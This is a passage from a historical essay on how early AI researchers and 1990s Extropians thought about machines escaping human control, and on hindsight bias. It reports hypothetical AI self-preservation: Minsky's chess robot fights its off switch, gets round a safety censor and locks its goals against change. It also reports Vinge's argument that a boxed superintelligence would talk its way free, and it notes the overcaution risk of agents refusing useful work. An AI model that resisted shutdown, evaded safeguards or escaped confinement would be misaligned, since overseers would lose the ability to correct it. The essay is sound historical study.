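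Minsky published this eleven years after he signed the Dartmouth proposal and eighteen years before the date Bostrom's endnote gives for his worries. It refutes the claim that the founders gave the danger no lip service. But it may be no more than lip service, since it is only half a sentence and leaves open whether losing control would be bad.

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke quoted that half sentence in *The Mind of the Machine*, published in Playboy in 1968. He called the words about whether we would want control "ominous" and complained that very few, if any, studies of computers' effects on society had addressed the problem. He thought people were too busy with the present, and that stories about stupid computers sending out bills for $1,000,000,004.95 had given them a false sense of security. Clarke was an outsider and may have missed some work, but his account from 1968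 is better evidence that the problem was neglected than a literature search that finds nothing fifty years later.

### Fredkin in 1979

Edward Fredkin left college at 19, became a fighter pilot, and started working with computers in 1956 because the Air Force sent him to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, according to the Computer History Museum's *Edward Fredkin*. McCorduck quoted him at length in her history of AI, *Machines Who Think* (1979), and he sounds more alarmed there than anyone at the Lake Como meeting.

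Fredkin worried partly about speed. He imagined two intelligent machines, Sam and George, talking to each other. If you knocked on Sam to ask what they were talking about, then before you had finished the question, Sam would have said more to George than all the people who ever lived have said in their lives. Fredkin concluded that machines would have little to do with us unless they condescended to. He also expected them to end up with goals of their own, since it would be very hard to keep something "a million times smarter than you as your slave". He said there might be a way to postpone or even avoid this, but he didn't know.

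Fredkin also did not think that pulling the plug would help. He argued that a machine that smart could keep people from unplugging it, whatever its real motives, perhaps by giving them a cure for some disease now and then. Good had made much the same argument in 1970, but there is no evidence that Fredkin had read it.

Much of what he told McCorduck was about why people could not simply leave AI alone. He said a five-dollar computer was now better than one that had cost five million dollars twenty years earlier. Before long, a paper boy would be able to buy all the hardware he needed with a month's earnings, and some lone genius might build AI in private. He thought licensing computers was impossible. Suddenly making any use of electricity a capital offence worldwide might work, but nothing milder would. He therefore said that Weizenbaum's call for restraint amounted to "bringing time to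 a halt".

The paper boy example shows how Fredkin thought people would build AI. He thought insight was scarce and expected computing power to become almost free. This was a sensible inference for someone who saw intelligence as a program that one brilliant person could discover, though it may seem quaint to a reader who now associates AI with a few rich companies and their data centres. It also made his problem harder, because nobody could inspect every garage where someone might build an AI.

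His proposals were less developed than his fears. He wanted people to bring AI about in whatever way promised to be best for all of society, and he thought that only another AI could detect one that a mad scientist was building in the mountains of Ecuador. He admitted that this defence relied on the same thing it was meant to guard against. He didn't say who should do the work, though he helped organise the "what if" conferences that McCarthy complained about in 1980.

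Fredkin also said in the interview that his colleagues got annoyed when he raised the subject. Some told him he was right, but that it would be "a great disservice to the world to mention all this". Others told him to wait until it was more obvious that AI was coming. He thought that would be too late, because a machine might make in hours the progress that had taken human society tens of thousands of years, and the Stanford AI laboratory might suddenly have immense power.

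If this account is accurate, some researchers kept quiet because they agreed with him, and we can infer almost nothing about what they believed from their silence in print. The account would also support Powell's charge that the establishment saw the danger and put off dealing with it. But we have only Fredkin's word for these conversations, and colleagues who said "Yes, you're right, but" may just have wanted him to stop talking.

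In the same chapter, McCorduck quotes Minsky's response to those who thought researchers should work on poverty and famine instead of AI. He said there should be "a certain number of people worrying" about whether AI would be a huge disaster or one of the best events in the universe. A 2023 version of Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* describes the occasional warnings by Minsky and Good as containing "no call to action". That is wrong about Good, who asked for an association, and at least unfair to Minsky.

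### The afterword to *True Names*

Minsky's fullest warning is in his afterword to Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, a novel whose characters spend much of their time plugged into a computer network. Muehlhauser's *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s* dates the original afterword to 1983. MIT hosts a slightly different version online, *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (Minsky, 1984), which is dated 1 October 1984.

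Minsky raises the danger while discussing how people use things they don't understand. He was convinced that ordinary programming would not last much longer. Instead of spelling out each step, people would convey what they wanted through words, gestures or examples, and "intention-understanding programs" would write the code. He looked forward to this, but thought it brought very serious risks.

Minsky's first point is that it is always dangerous to let a servant choose the means. The more methods we leave open, the more likely we are to discover too late that the servant has misinterpreted our goals, "perhaps even maliciously". His examples are Faust, the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw. Wiener had used the last two for the same purpose.

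Minsky then went further than Wiener and argued that people deceive themselves when they say they know what they want and just can't express it clearly enough. He thought this claim relied on a mistaken, pre-Freudian picture of the self, in which a pure being with unmixed wishes sits at the centre of the mind. Wiener had told people to make certain that a machine's purpose was the one they really desired, which assumes that such a purpose exists. If Minsky was right, better ways of communicating with machines would solve only part of the problem, because people are also confused about what they want.

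This leads to what he called the ultimate risk. Deciding what we want is hard work, so we will be tempted to build programs that make themselves more and more powerful and let them decide for us. If a genie offered you three wishes, he asked, wouldn't you use the first to find out what you wanted most? But if machines become that powerful, "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours.

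He illustrated such an accident with examples from fiction but didn't explain how it would happen. The robots in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* protect us from ourselves, and the computer in *Colossus* saves us from an enemy we hadn't suspected. HAL, in Arthur C. Clarke's story, decides that we can't properly appreciate the mission we gave it. Vinge's villain, the Mailman, has ambitions of its own. These are different failures, and preventing one would not necessarily prevent the others.

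Muehlhauser's timeline lists Williamson's story as an early account of AI risk but doesn't show that anyone in AI learned from it. Minsky, one of the field's founders, cites the story when explaining the danger. He had certainly read the stories he uses as examples, though he may have had the idea first and looked for stories afterwards.

### "They will be our children"

In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, published in *Scientific American*, Minsky (1994) answered the question in his title: "Yes, but they will be our children." Most of the article is about escaping the limits of the body. Medicine would replace worn-out organs, and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) would eventually replace the brain, until we had made ourselves into machines. Minsky thought it made little sense to ask whether machines would replace us, since that divided people and machines into "us" and "them".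 The new minds might think a million times faster than ours, so half a minute would seem to them about as long as a year.

He no longer mentioned an accident caused by careless design. His only remaining warning was that we must take care with things that can reproduce themselves, including human beings. But he did ask what our "mind-children" should know, how many of them we should make, and who should decide their attributes.

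Minsky was blunter in conversation. *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* (Horgan, 2026) is a revised account of a day the science writer John Horgan spent with him in May 1993. Minsky called Horgan racist for objecting that discoveries by machines would be machine science, not human science. He also called people "dressed up chimpanzees" and thought we should devote ourselves to creating beings smarter than we are. Before the visit, a former associate had begged Horgan not to exploit Minsky's taste for outrageous remarks, and advised him to print nothing that Minsky hadn't said three times.

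Minsky's afterword is compatible with the rest of what he said, so neither has to be dismissed as showmanship. He shared much of the present view of what could go wrong, and feared machines that put their own goals first because somebody had designed them carelessly. But he welcomed successors that people had designed well. He doesn't seem to have minded the end of human control as such, and had already wondered in 1966 whether we would want to keep it. Many people who worry about AI today would count losing it as a catastrophe in itself.

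### The robot that wouldn't stop playing chess

Minsky also worked on these problems in fiction. He wrote *The Turing Option* (1992) with the novelist Harry Harrison, who handled the plot while Minsky supplied the science. Harrison and their editor cut two of Minsky's chapters because they slowed the story down. Minsky disagreed at the time but later decided they had been completely right. He eventually put the chapters online.

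In Minsky's chapters (1992), an inventor named Brian asks his robot, Robin, to play chess. Robin keeps getting stuck, so the part of its mind that supervises the rest adds a new top-level goal, to let nothing interfere with playing chess. Robin then spends all its time imagining obstacles. When Brian reaches for the off switch, Robin pushes him away and cuts his arm. It does this because being switched off would stop the game, not because it is hostile to Brian.

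Brian then tries a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. He installs a censor that blocks any action likely to injure someone. When Robin tries to booby-trap the switch with a high-voltage line, the censor stops it. Robin then welds a metal plate over the switch, so the censor no longer treats the switch as dangerous, and Robin wires it up. Brian makes the censor smarter, and it begins to guard against negligence as well. Robin then blunts every tool and welds all the hard objects into one immovable lump, adding the welder last.

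Later Robin refuses to reveal what it has learned about a crime, because the answer might cause someone mental pain, and eventually deletes its own memory. Brian concludes that "simple commandments just don't work" once machines are this smart. He then copies the instincts from his own brain, which works much better and gives the robot something like sympathy. But after more upgrades Robin moves its goals to a part of memory where nothing can alter them, because it fears that if its values changed, everything that now seems good to it might seem bad.

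A present-day alignment researcher would recognise almost all of this, since the field now studies machines that resist being switched off, satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose, and protect their goals from change. Minsky, however, introduced the chapters as being about "how to keep a robot (or person) from going insane", and thought a book on the subject should be called "robopsychology", Asimov's word. Brian treats each disaster as another bug, and the tone is mostly comic. The chapters are good evidence of what Minsky could imagine in 1992, but no evidence of what he told his profession, since the novel's readers never saw them.

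### The Riemann hypothesis

A better-known story about a single-minded machine is also attributed to Minsky. In it, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing material to work on the problem, exterminating humanity in the process. Short biographies of Minsky report that he warned of a milder version, in which the machine takes over the earth's resources to build supercomputers.

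The Alignment Forum's entry on the story, *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, is more careful. It says the idea "possibly originates" from Minsky, in slightly different words, but names no text of his. It refers readers to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) for details. Nobody seems to have found a text by Minsky that contains the story. It isn't in his account of the risks in the *True Names* afterword, in the chess robot's adventures or in the 1994 article.

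Muehlhauser quotes the nearest thing to a source, a 2015 recollection by Eric Drexler, who is known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler described a conversation from around 1990, when Minsky chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky remarked that an infant who wants a drink of water takes on learning to talk as a subgoal. In the same way, a machine trying to play perfect chess might take on the subgoal of turning the universe's resources into computers. Perfect chess would take an enormous amount of calculation, so such a machine could always use another computer.

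Drexler was recalling the conversation 25 years later, when this argument had become standard among people who worried about AI, so he could have remembered it as clearer than it was. But the discarded chapters make his memory more credible. Within about two years of the conversation, Minsky was writing about a machine that did harm because of subgoals it derived from playing chess. The chapters support only half of what Drexler remembered, though, because Robin defends its off switch but doesn't seize any resources.

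Minsky probably did make the argument, and probably about chess. He may also have used the Riemann hypothesis in a talk, or someone retelling the argument may have replaced chess with a grander problem. The logic is the same in both versions, but there is no text to support quoting the Riemann version as Minsky's own words.

### A planner that asks before it deletes

Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, argued in *The First Law of Robotics* that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was some credible way of making them safe. The conference paper, subtitled "a call to arms", proposed a method for doing this and gave two examples of agents causing harm while following orders. A robot told to fill a pothole does so but leaves its steamroller in the traffic, along with lumps of tar and a patch of oil. A software agent told to get disk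 use below 90 per cent deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up.

Weld and Etzioni's method was for planning programs, a standard kind of symbolic AI. A planner starts with a description of the world, a goal, and a list of actions and their effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. They added two kinds of constraint. The stronger, *dont-disturb*, takes a condition C. A plan satisfies it if every instance of C that was true at the start is still true after each action. The agent doesn't have to repair violations that existed at the start, so a set of these constraints can never contradict itself.

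For the disk, the condition is that every document must either still exist as a file or be on a backup tape. Suppose the planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex. It compares the effect of deletion with the condition and works out that the two conflict unless the file is on tape. It then has four options:

1. Disavow the problem, if the effect was already true at the start. It wasn't, because the file exists.
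2. Confront it, if the action has the harmful effect only in certain circumstances, by making sure that those circumstances don't arise. Deletion always deletes, so this fails too.
3. Evade it, by making the other half of the condition true. The planner can copy the file to tape first.
4. Refuse the action and look for another way to free up space.

So the agent either backs up the file or leaves it alone. If there is no other way to reach the goal, it disobeys.

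The weaker constraint, *restore*, is for tidiness and has to hold only when the plan is finished. For example, an agent might unpack compressed files to search them, as long as it compresses them again afterwards. Safety takes priority over the user's order, which takes priority over tidiness. The check itself takes little computation, and the amount grows with the number of effects an action has multiplied by the length of the constraint. However, a planner that has to avoid harm may need to search much longer for a plan and may never find one.

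Weld and Etzioni acknowledged assuming that their agent knows everything relevant about the starting situation, that nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and that every action has exactly its listed effects. At the end, they asked whether constraints like theirs were even the right way to represent harm. The planner also protects only what somebody has thought to write down, so a rule about documents doesn't protect photographs.

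They had less hope for the second half of Asimov's law, which forbids harm through inaction. An agent that tried to obey it might turn down useful work and spend all its time checking for danger, and they guessed that users would find this extremely annoying. Minsky's smarter censor, which wrecked the laboratory to make it safe, goes wrong in a similar way.

Weld and Etzioni's call to arms drew some response, including a workshop paper by Pynadath and Tambe (2001), *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, subtitled "A Response to the Call to Arms". Shortly before Weld and Etzioni wrote, the consultant Roger Clarke had considered what Asimov's laws implied for information technology in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), a two-part article in a magazine for computing professionals. More than twenty years after the call to arms, Etzioni proposed a new set of rules, which Robohub's *Isaac Asimov's 3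 laws of AI updated* describes. By then he had also become a well-known sceptic about the danger of superintelligence.

The 1994 paper is about software that people were already building, and it notes that nothing like Asimov's robot brains could yet be built. It belongs to AI safety as fully as later work does if the field is defined broadly, but it barely counts under the narrow definition, even though Wiener also described its central problem, an agent that causes harm while doing what it was told.

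### Who heard, and what they did

Symbolic AI researchers did raise the danger. Minsky alone raised it three times, in 1966, in McCorduck's book and in the afterword, which is enough to pass the test that Horgan's adviser recommended. But his warnings appeared in a popular science magazine, a history for general readers and the back of a science-fiction novel, and Fredkin's appeared in the same history. Only Weld and Etzioni made their case at the field's main conference, and they were worried about deleted files. A graduate student who read only technical papers could have gone through the whole period without encountering the idea that machines might escape human control.

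Research that changed as a result is harder to find. A lack of records is better evidence about research than about private worries, because a research programme leaves grants, students and papers. Weld and Etzioni's work left all three and was partly funded by the US Navy's research office and the National Science Foundation, so funders were evidently willing to pay for research that touched on safety. No comparable research on the larger danger is known. Minsky, who had founded MIT's AI laboratory, thought that some people should be worrying about disaster, but there is no sign that he assigned anyone there to do so. Fredkin said he couldn't persuade anyone else in the field to worry as he did.

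His colleagues weren't necessarily careless. In 1972, 41 per cent of the computer scientists who answered Michie's question about timing expected human-level machines to take more than fifty years. To someone who still thought so in 1979, the advice to wait until AI was more obviously on its way would have seemed sensible. Fredkin objected that progress would be slow until it was suddenly very fast, so AI's approach would become obvious too late for that to be useful. His colleagues needed to answer this objection even if they were right about the fifty years, but McCorduck's interview doesn't record an answer.

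## What 1990s futurists expected of superintelligence

Fredkin complained in 1979 that other researchers would not worry about a sudden leap in machine intelligence. Twenty years later, the Extropians could spend weeks arguing about one by email. Later accounts of them differ. *The AI Doomers*, an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, traces the whole AI risk debate to the Extropians and introduces them as extreme techno-optimists who saw what "no one else was thinking about at the time". But Good, Fredkin and Minsky had all been thinking about it. A LessWrong post, *a double feature on the extropians*, reports surprise at how much of today's debate about AI and existential risk "had already been covered in 1996".

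Several of the best-known Extropians were neither naive enthusiasts nor people who already held the views of today's safety researchers. People can remember the group as either, and it is easy to find individual members who fit each description.

### Moravec, Vinge and More

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec wrote that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", because even machines merely as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competition. He still gave a reason to rush to build them, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes. He argued that the universe will sooner or later produce a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster that a small culture can't survive. A bigger and more competent culture can deal with more dangers, and larger disasters happen less often, so a culture that grows fast enough has some chance of surviving forever.

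The argument works only if machines count as part of our culture, as Moravec thought they did. He saw them as our descendants and accepted that they would succeed us, much as Minsky did in 1994. If machines replace human beings, the machines' ability to deflect asteroids is little comfort to someone who wants human beings to survive. Like many who worry about AI now, Moravec expected people to lose their place to machines, but he did not regard this as a reason to stop building them.

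Vinge was more worried in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He used "the Singularity" for the creation of superhuman intelligence and the runaway progress that would follow, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Eric Drexler had argued that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them or building rules into them. Vinge answered the case for confinement by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One day for the masters would be more than 2,700 years for the prisoner, who would surely think of some "helpful advice" that led to freedom. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous kind. He thought competition would also defeat laws against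 building such machines.

Vinge named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible result of superintelligence, and perhaps not the scariest, given how people treat animals. He had hoped to show that enhancing human intelligence would be clearly safer than building AI, but admitted he couldn't. He thought evolution had made people treat competition as deadly, so a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". He gave no probability for any of these outcomes. He hoped at most that people might influence how the process began.

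The Extropian Principles are the best evidence of naive enthusiasm among 1990s futurists, but they are poor evidence of what Extropians thought might go wrong, because a movement's principles set out what its members should strive for. Max More, the philosopher who led the movement, wrote them. The 1993 version has five headings, none of them about danger: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order.

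### What survives of the mailing list

The Extropians' mailing list is better evidence because members were arguing with each other, but the public can read only posts from mid-1996 onward. In August that year More explained that the list had always been private until then, partly so that people could speak freely without their employers finding out. Forwarding a post had required its writer's permission. Tim Freeman, a subscriber, concluded that anything of value on the old list was "essentially lost".

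Accounts of the gap differ. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that the posts from before 1998 were private. After a reader found posts from 1996 and 1997 in the archive, he said he had probably got the year wrong. More's statements seem to conflict too. In 1996 he wrote that there was no archive for the first five years, but when Yudkowsky lamented the loss in 1999, More told him that he had kept practically everything since the list began in 1991 or 1992. He probably meant in 1996 that there was no public archive. The early posts may still exist, but until someone publishes them, nobody can show that an idea first appeared on the list in 1998 or that members ignored a danger in 1993.

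*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes about 130,000 surviving messages by some 2,000 authors. It also repeats Wikipedia's list of eleven notable members, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Minsky. These eleven make up about half of one per cent of the authors. Readers tend to look up people they have heard of, and most of those who stayed prominent in this debate did so because they kept writing about superintelligence. Their posts probably make superintelligence look like a more common concern on the mailing list than it was.

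### The discussion of September 1998

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. As Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and the mailing list then discussed the subject for two weeks. Hanson had also invited Good, Minsky, Moravec and Drexler, but none of them commented. (Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) republished eight of the comments as a book chapter.)

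Most of the argument was about speed. Hanson quoted an illustration from an essay by Yudkowsky, in which computers as intelligent as people take over the work of making computers faster. They first double their speed in two years. The next doubling also takes two years of their own time, but only one calendar year, because they now think twice as fast. The one after that takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, their speed becomes infinite after four years.

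Hanson objected that hardware had not improved faster in proportion to the number of people working on it, and that doubling the workforce next year would hardly halve the time until performance next doubled. He also argued that engineers make the easiest improvements first, so the work gets harder as they get smarter. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only to illustrate positive feedback, and that a realistic forecast would have to include nanotechnology, quantum computing and minds that were better as well as faster.

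Hanson called Vinge's expectation of superhuman AI within decades, followed by very rapid change, "a radical claim few people endorse". Vinge was less committed to it than Hanson had assumed. He rated a very sudden takeoff as the most likely outcome, but the second most likely was no Singularity, because people might never learn to manage such complex software.

The dispute about speed explains why some of the commenters were calm. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity" because a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, doubted that any one group could use AI to dominate the rest, because there would be competing groups and early prototypes. Even nuclear weapons had not let the United States stop others from building them. Both men relied on the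 world around AI to slow it down, not on the machines being kind, though a reader who expects a sudden takeoff may conclude that they trusted AI.

Few of the thirteen wrote much about how superintelligent machines would treat people. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, doubted that such machines would want to rule us. He pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that people and bacteria can both be considered the dominant species because their interests are mostly different.

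In 1998, Bostrom thought a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made "a serious mistake". He rejected the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would revolt and choose a worthier goal. He wrote that there was nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anybody would build it. He used this example to show that a machine would keep whatever goal it had, and he expected its makers to choose a sensible one. His later example of a machine that makes paperclips looks very similar, but he used it to warn about an accident.

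### The case for delay, March 1999

Six months later, members of the list argued about Yudkowsky's plan to write a "seed AI", a program that could improve itself until it became a Power, their word for a superintelligence. He gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. His main fear was a war fought with nanotechnology, which he expected before 2015. His most realistic date for a successful seed AI was 2020, so he wanted to speed up AI development.

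In the thread *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, a subscriber who signed as den Otter objected that Yudkowsky overestimated the danger of war and underestimated the danger of superintelligent Powers. He likened the difference to that between "monkeys with fancy toys" and God. He argued that no human could predict what a Power would do, so everyone would be at its mercy. In his view, a rational person would delay the Singularity "at (almost?) any cost until he can transcend himself", which meant until people could upload their minds into computers. He suggested spending the decades until then in a small colony on Mars.

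Someone searching the archive for early calls to pause AI would find Den Otter's, but his purpose was unusual. He wanted to be the Power himself, not to wait until AI was safe for humanity, and he thought a Power that began as another human being was just as unacceptable as an AI.

Michael Lorrey told den Otter that delay was not practical. Yudkowsky argued that if AI Powers were hostile, uploaded humans who became Powers almost certainly would be too, so only the first person to upload would benefit. He put den Otter's chance of being that person at no more than one in a hundred, and added that waiting would also make a war more likely. In a later message he called our treatment by the Powers "a fifty-fifty coinflip". By these figures, den Otter would do better to wait only if the chance of a benevolent AI was below about 1%, so Yudkowsky could recommend building one as fast as possible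 "almost regardless of the relative probability of AI hostility and AI benevolence".

This argument treats the odds as fixed. If careful work could raise the chance of a benevolent AI from 50% to 90%, rushing would lose most of that gain. Bostrom came closest to pointing this out in a reply to Billy Brown, who had written that the scary stories about the Singularity didn't make sense because a Power would soon have technology so exotic that it would not care about "something as prosaic as its supply of atoms". Brown thought delay only meant that more people would die before anyone achieved practical immortality. Bostrom asked why a Power wouldn't care. If having our atoms made it even slightly better off, it might kill everyone, unless people had been "wise enough" to make it ethical.

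Yudkowsky did not yet think that human effort would determine whether people survived superintelligence. In October 1999 a correspondent named Xiaoguang Li put the chance that people would be insignificant to a Power, or superintelligence, at more than 99%, comparing us to virus particles. Yudkowsky's argument for haste fails at roughly that figure. He replied that he would not put our chance of survival below 10% or above 60%. But he was fairly certain that if benevolent Powers were possible, it would be because nothing stood in their way, "not because we mounted a heroic effort and overcame the resistance". Another correspondent summed up his position as "the powers will eat us if the powers will eat us". Alignment research is an attempt at the kind of heroic effort that Yudkowsky then thought would not affect the outcome.

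### Joy's call to stop

In the same message, Yudkowsky wrote, "We can't slow down." In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that we should. His article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could all produce things that copy themselves. Joy drew on Moravec's forecast that robots would displace us, and asked people to give up the most dangerous research.

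That month Joy debated the subject at Stanford with Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle and others. According to a subscriber's account on the Extropians list, Joy put the chance of human extinction at 30% to 50% and talked mostly about engineered diseases. The subscriber found Joy authoritarian and suspected him of seeking fame, but thought many of his concerns were valid. The subscriber had never got the impression from the list that its members ruled out extinction.

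Merkle answered Joy that tiny machines could not run out of control if they could do nothing without a constant broadcast of instructions. The subscriber pointed out that someone could broadcast bad instructions. More's reply, "Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future", argued that relinquishment would not work and would lose the lives new technology could save. Like Vinge's paper, these answers mostly accepted that the technology could be dangerous. They disputed whether anyone could stop it and what would be lost by stopping it.

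### How Yudkowsky and Bostrom changed

Yudkowsky's comment for Hanson's 1998 discussion is the clearest record of his early view. "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity," he wrote. He did not know whether superintelligences would improve the species that built them or take it apart "for spare atoms". He favoured building one anyway because he thought that, if there are moral truths, a superintelligence would be better placed to discover and act on them. If it exterminated us, he argued, it would have reasons that we would accept if we were as intelligent. He admitted that morality might not work like this, in which case he could be "suicidally wrong".

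He also opposed giving an AI a goal such as serving humans. He argued that the machine might come to understand "humans" as including robots, and that it would keep acting even after its reasoning had gone wrong. He preferred a machine that worked out its own goals by logic, because if its logic failed, it would have no goals left and would stop.

In January 2000 Yudkowsky was still asking in what sense AI was not something to be excited about. The correspondent he asked gave the Singularity a 50% chance of turning out well. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute later that year, so its founding doesn't mark his change of mind. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten attributes the institute's early hurry to Yudkowsky's fear that nanotechnology would kill us first.

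"Creating Friendly AI" (2001) is the first long text in which Yudkowsky treats an AI's attitude to people as something its designers must get right. It makes benevolence the machine's top goal, though in 1998 he had called imposing a goal on an AI "a hideously bad idea". To address his earlier worry about words changing their meaning, he proposed that the machine treat its programmers' description of the goal as an imperfect account of what they meant, and keep correcting it. He had dismissed the heroic effort in October 1999, but by 2001 he had changed his mind about the need for it. He still planned to build a superintelligence and thought he knew how.

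Yudkowsky later remembered his early views as simpler than they were. In December 2004 he mentioned in passing how mistaken he had once been about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. But in 1998 he had raised the possibility that they would use us for spare atoms, and in 1999 he had called their treatment of us a coin flip. His 2004 remark may have referred to the years before 1998, or to his belief that superintelligences would do what was right, which did not necessarily include keeping us alive. Either way, a reader who relied on the remark would misunderstand why he had wanted AI soon. In 1999, at least, he wanted it soon because he thought the alternatives were worse, not because he was sure it would be kind.

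Bostrom changed his view more gradually. His 1998 paper "How Long Before Superintelligence?" was mainly about timing and mentioned the possibility of a serious mistake only briefly. His 2002 paper on existential risks listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity could end, with an example much like the Riemann hypothesis story. By 2003 he treated such a mistake as the main danger, and his paper that year on the ethics of advanced AI described a superintelligence that fills the earth and then space with paperclip factories.

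### The reunion of 2026

On 9 January 2026, More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the designer Natasha Vita-More, another prominent Extropian, argued about AI at an online event she organised. The accounts of it are not neutral. The organisers' page, Human+ AI Project, calls Yudkowsky's metaphors "weak foundations". Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) is by a transhumanist reporter, who felt that the same people were discussing the same issues as in the late 1990s.

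Max More stressed that everyone is dying of ageing and that AI might prevent it, so not building it has a downside too. Brown had made the same argument in 1999. Anders Sandberg thought several layers of imperfect safeguards might be enough, which fits his 1998 view that no single group was likely to get far ahead of all the others.

Mindplex describes Yudkowsky as a former evangelist for superintelligence who radically changed his mind. This is right about what he wanted people to do, but it suggests that he used to expect a good outcome, and he had actually put the chance at about even. His advice has changed more than his estimate of the danger might suggest. He once wrote that we can't slow down, but he now wants a treaty under which the United States and China would bomb data centres in a country that defied it.

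He has also changed his mind about enhanced humans. In 1999 he thought Powers that had started as people would be no safer than AI. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the event, reports that he now has "some hope" for making humans smarter, because many of them start out friendly. This brings him close to den Otter, who also wanted to hold AI back until people could enhance themselves, though den Otter wanted this for his own sake.

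Some of Yudkowsky's recollections are accurate for later years but not for 1998. According to Stellar Moments, he recalled Friendly AI as a plan to build a mind from scratch with a clean design, unlike today's trained systems, whose workings nobody can inspect. This describes his 2001 text well. In 1998, however, he was willing to copy from DNA or build an AI out of human neurons, and wrote that "if a method works, we'll use it". He also told the others that they differed in their predictions, not their values. But their values did differ in 1998, when he announced that if it came down to "Us or Them", he was with Them.

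Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said that he might have invented the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom was using a similar example, park benches, by September 1998, but that doesn't show who first thought of paperclips. The posts from before 1996 might show who did.

### Friendly, hostile or indifferent

Six people in the discussions of 1998 and 1999 gave fairly clear views on how superintelligent machines would treat us by default. Brown thought there was little chance they would harm us, and Nielsen doubted that they would bother to dominate us. Li thought we would almost certainly not matter to them. Bostrom thought in 1999 that we might die if they had any use for our atoms and nobody had made them ethical. Den Otter thought their behaviour was impossible to predict, and Yudkowsky gave even odds.

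None of the six expected machines to hate people, and none was confident that machines would care about us. Brown, Nielsen, Li and Bostrom all described machines that would be indifferent unless someone made them otherwise, but they disagreed about whether that indifference would be fatal. Brown thought a Power would ignore us because it would have more worthwhile things to do than collect atoms, while Bostrom thought it would kill us because it would have no reason to leave any atoms unused. Many safety researchers today believe something close to Bostrom's view, but in these exchanges it was one opinion among several, and he gave it in two sentences.

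Six of the some 2,000 people who wrote to the list can't show what the whole group expected. The six had also chosen to discuss superintelligence, and people who found the subject dull or silly presumably stayed out. Drawing messages on the subject at random from the archive and sorting them by what their writers expected would give a better estimate, but no such count is known, and one would still leave out the first five years.

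## What early alignment writers expected, and how it is remembered

By 2004, Yudkowsky remembered his views from a few years earlier as simpler than they had been. This kind of error is common, and psychologists have found that people misremember their own predictions within weeks, even when they have nothing to gain by it.

### How people misremember predictions

Baruch Fischhoff published the best-known experiments in 1975. Students read a short account of fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, then gave probabilities to four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the account. Each of four other groups also read that a different one of these outcomes had happened. The group with no ending put the chance of a British victory at about 34%, while the group that had read of a British victory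 put it at about 57% based on the rest of the account. Students who had read false endings also thought those endings likelier, so knowledge of history doesn't explain the result.

In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome, or as other students who hadn't seen it would. They still rated the reported outcome as too likely. Trying to ignore what happened doesn't work very well, and people overestimate others' foresight as well as their own.

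These students had made no predictions beforehand, so they had nothing to misremember. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested people's memory of their own predictions, using President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Shortly before each trip, they asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of each of fifteen possible events, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Weeks or months later, they asked the same students, without warning, to recall their estimates and say which events had happened. About three quarters remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was about two thirds among those asked within a couple of weeks, and over four fifths among those asked after three to six months.

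Later research has mostly confirmed hindsight bias but found it modest. In 1991 Christensen-Szalanski and Willham combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely. Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies in 2004 and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't. In 2021 Chen and colleagues reported repeating one of Fischhoff's 1975 experiments with 890 people and finding a somewhat larger effect, about 0.6 standard deviations.

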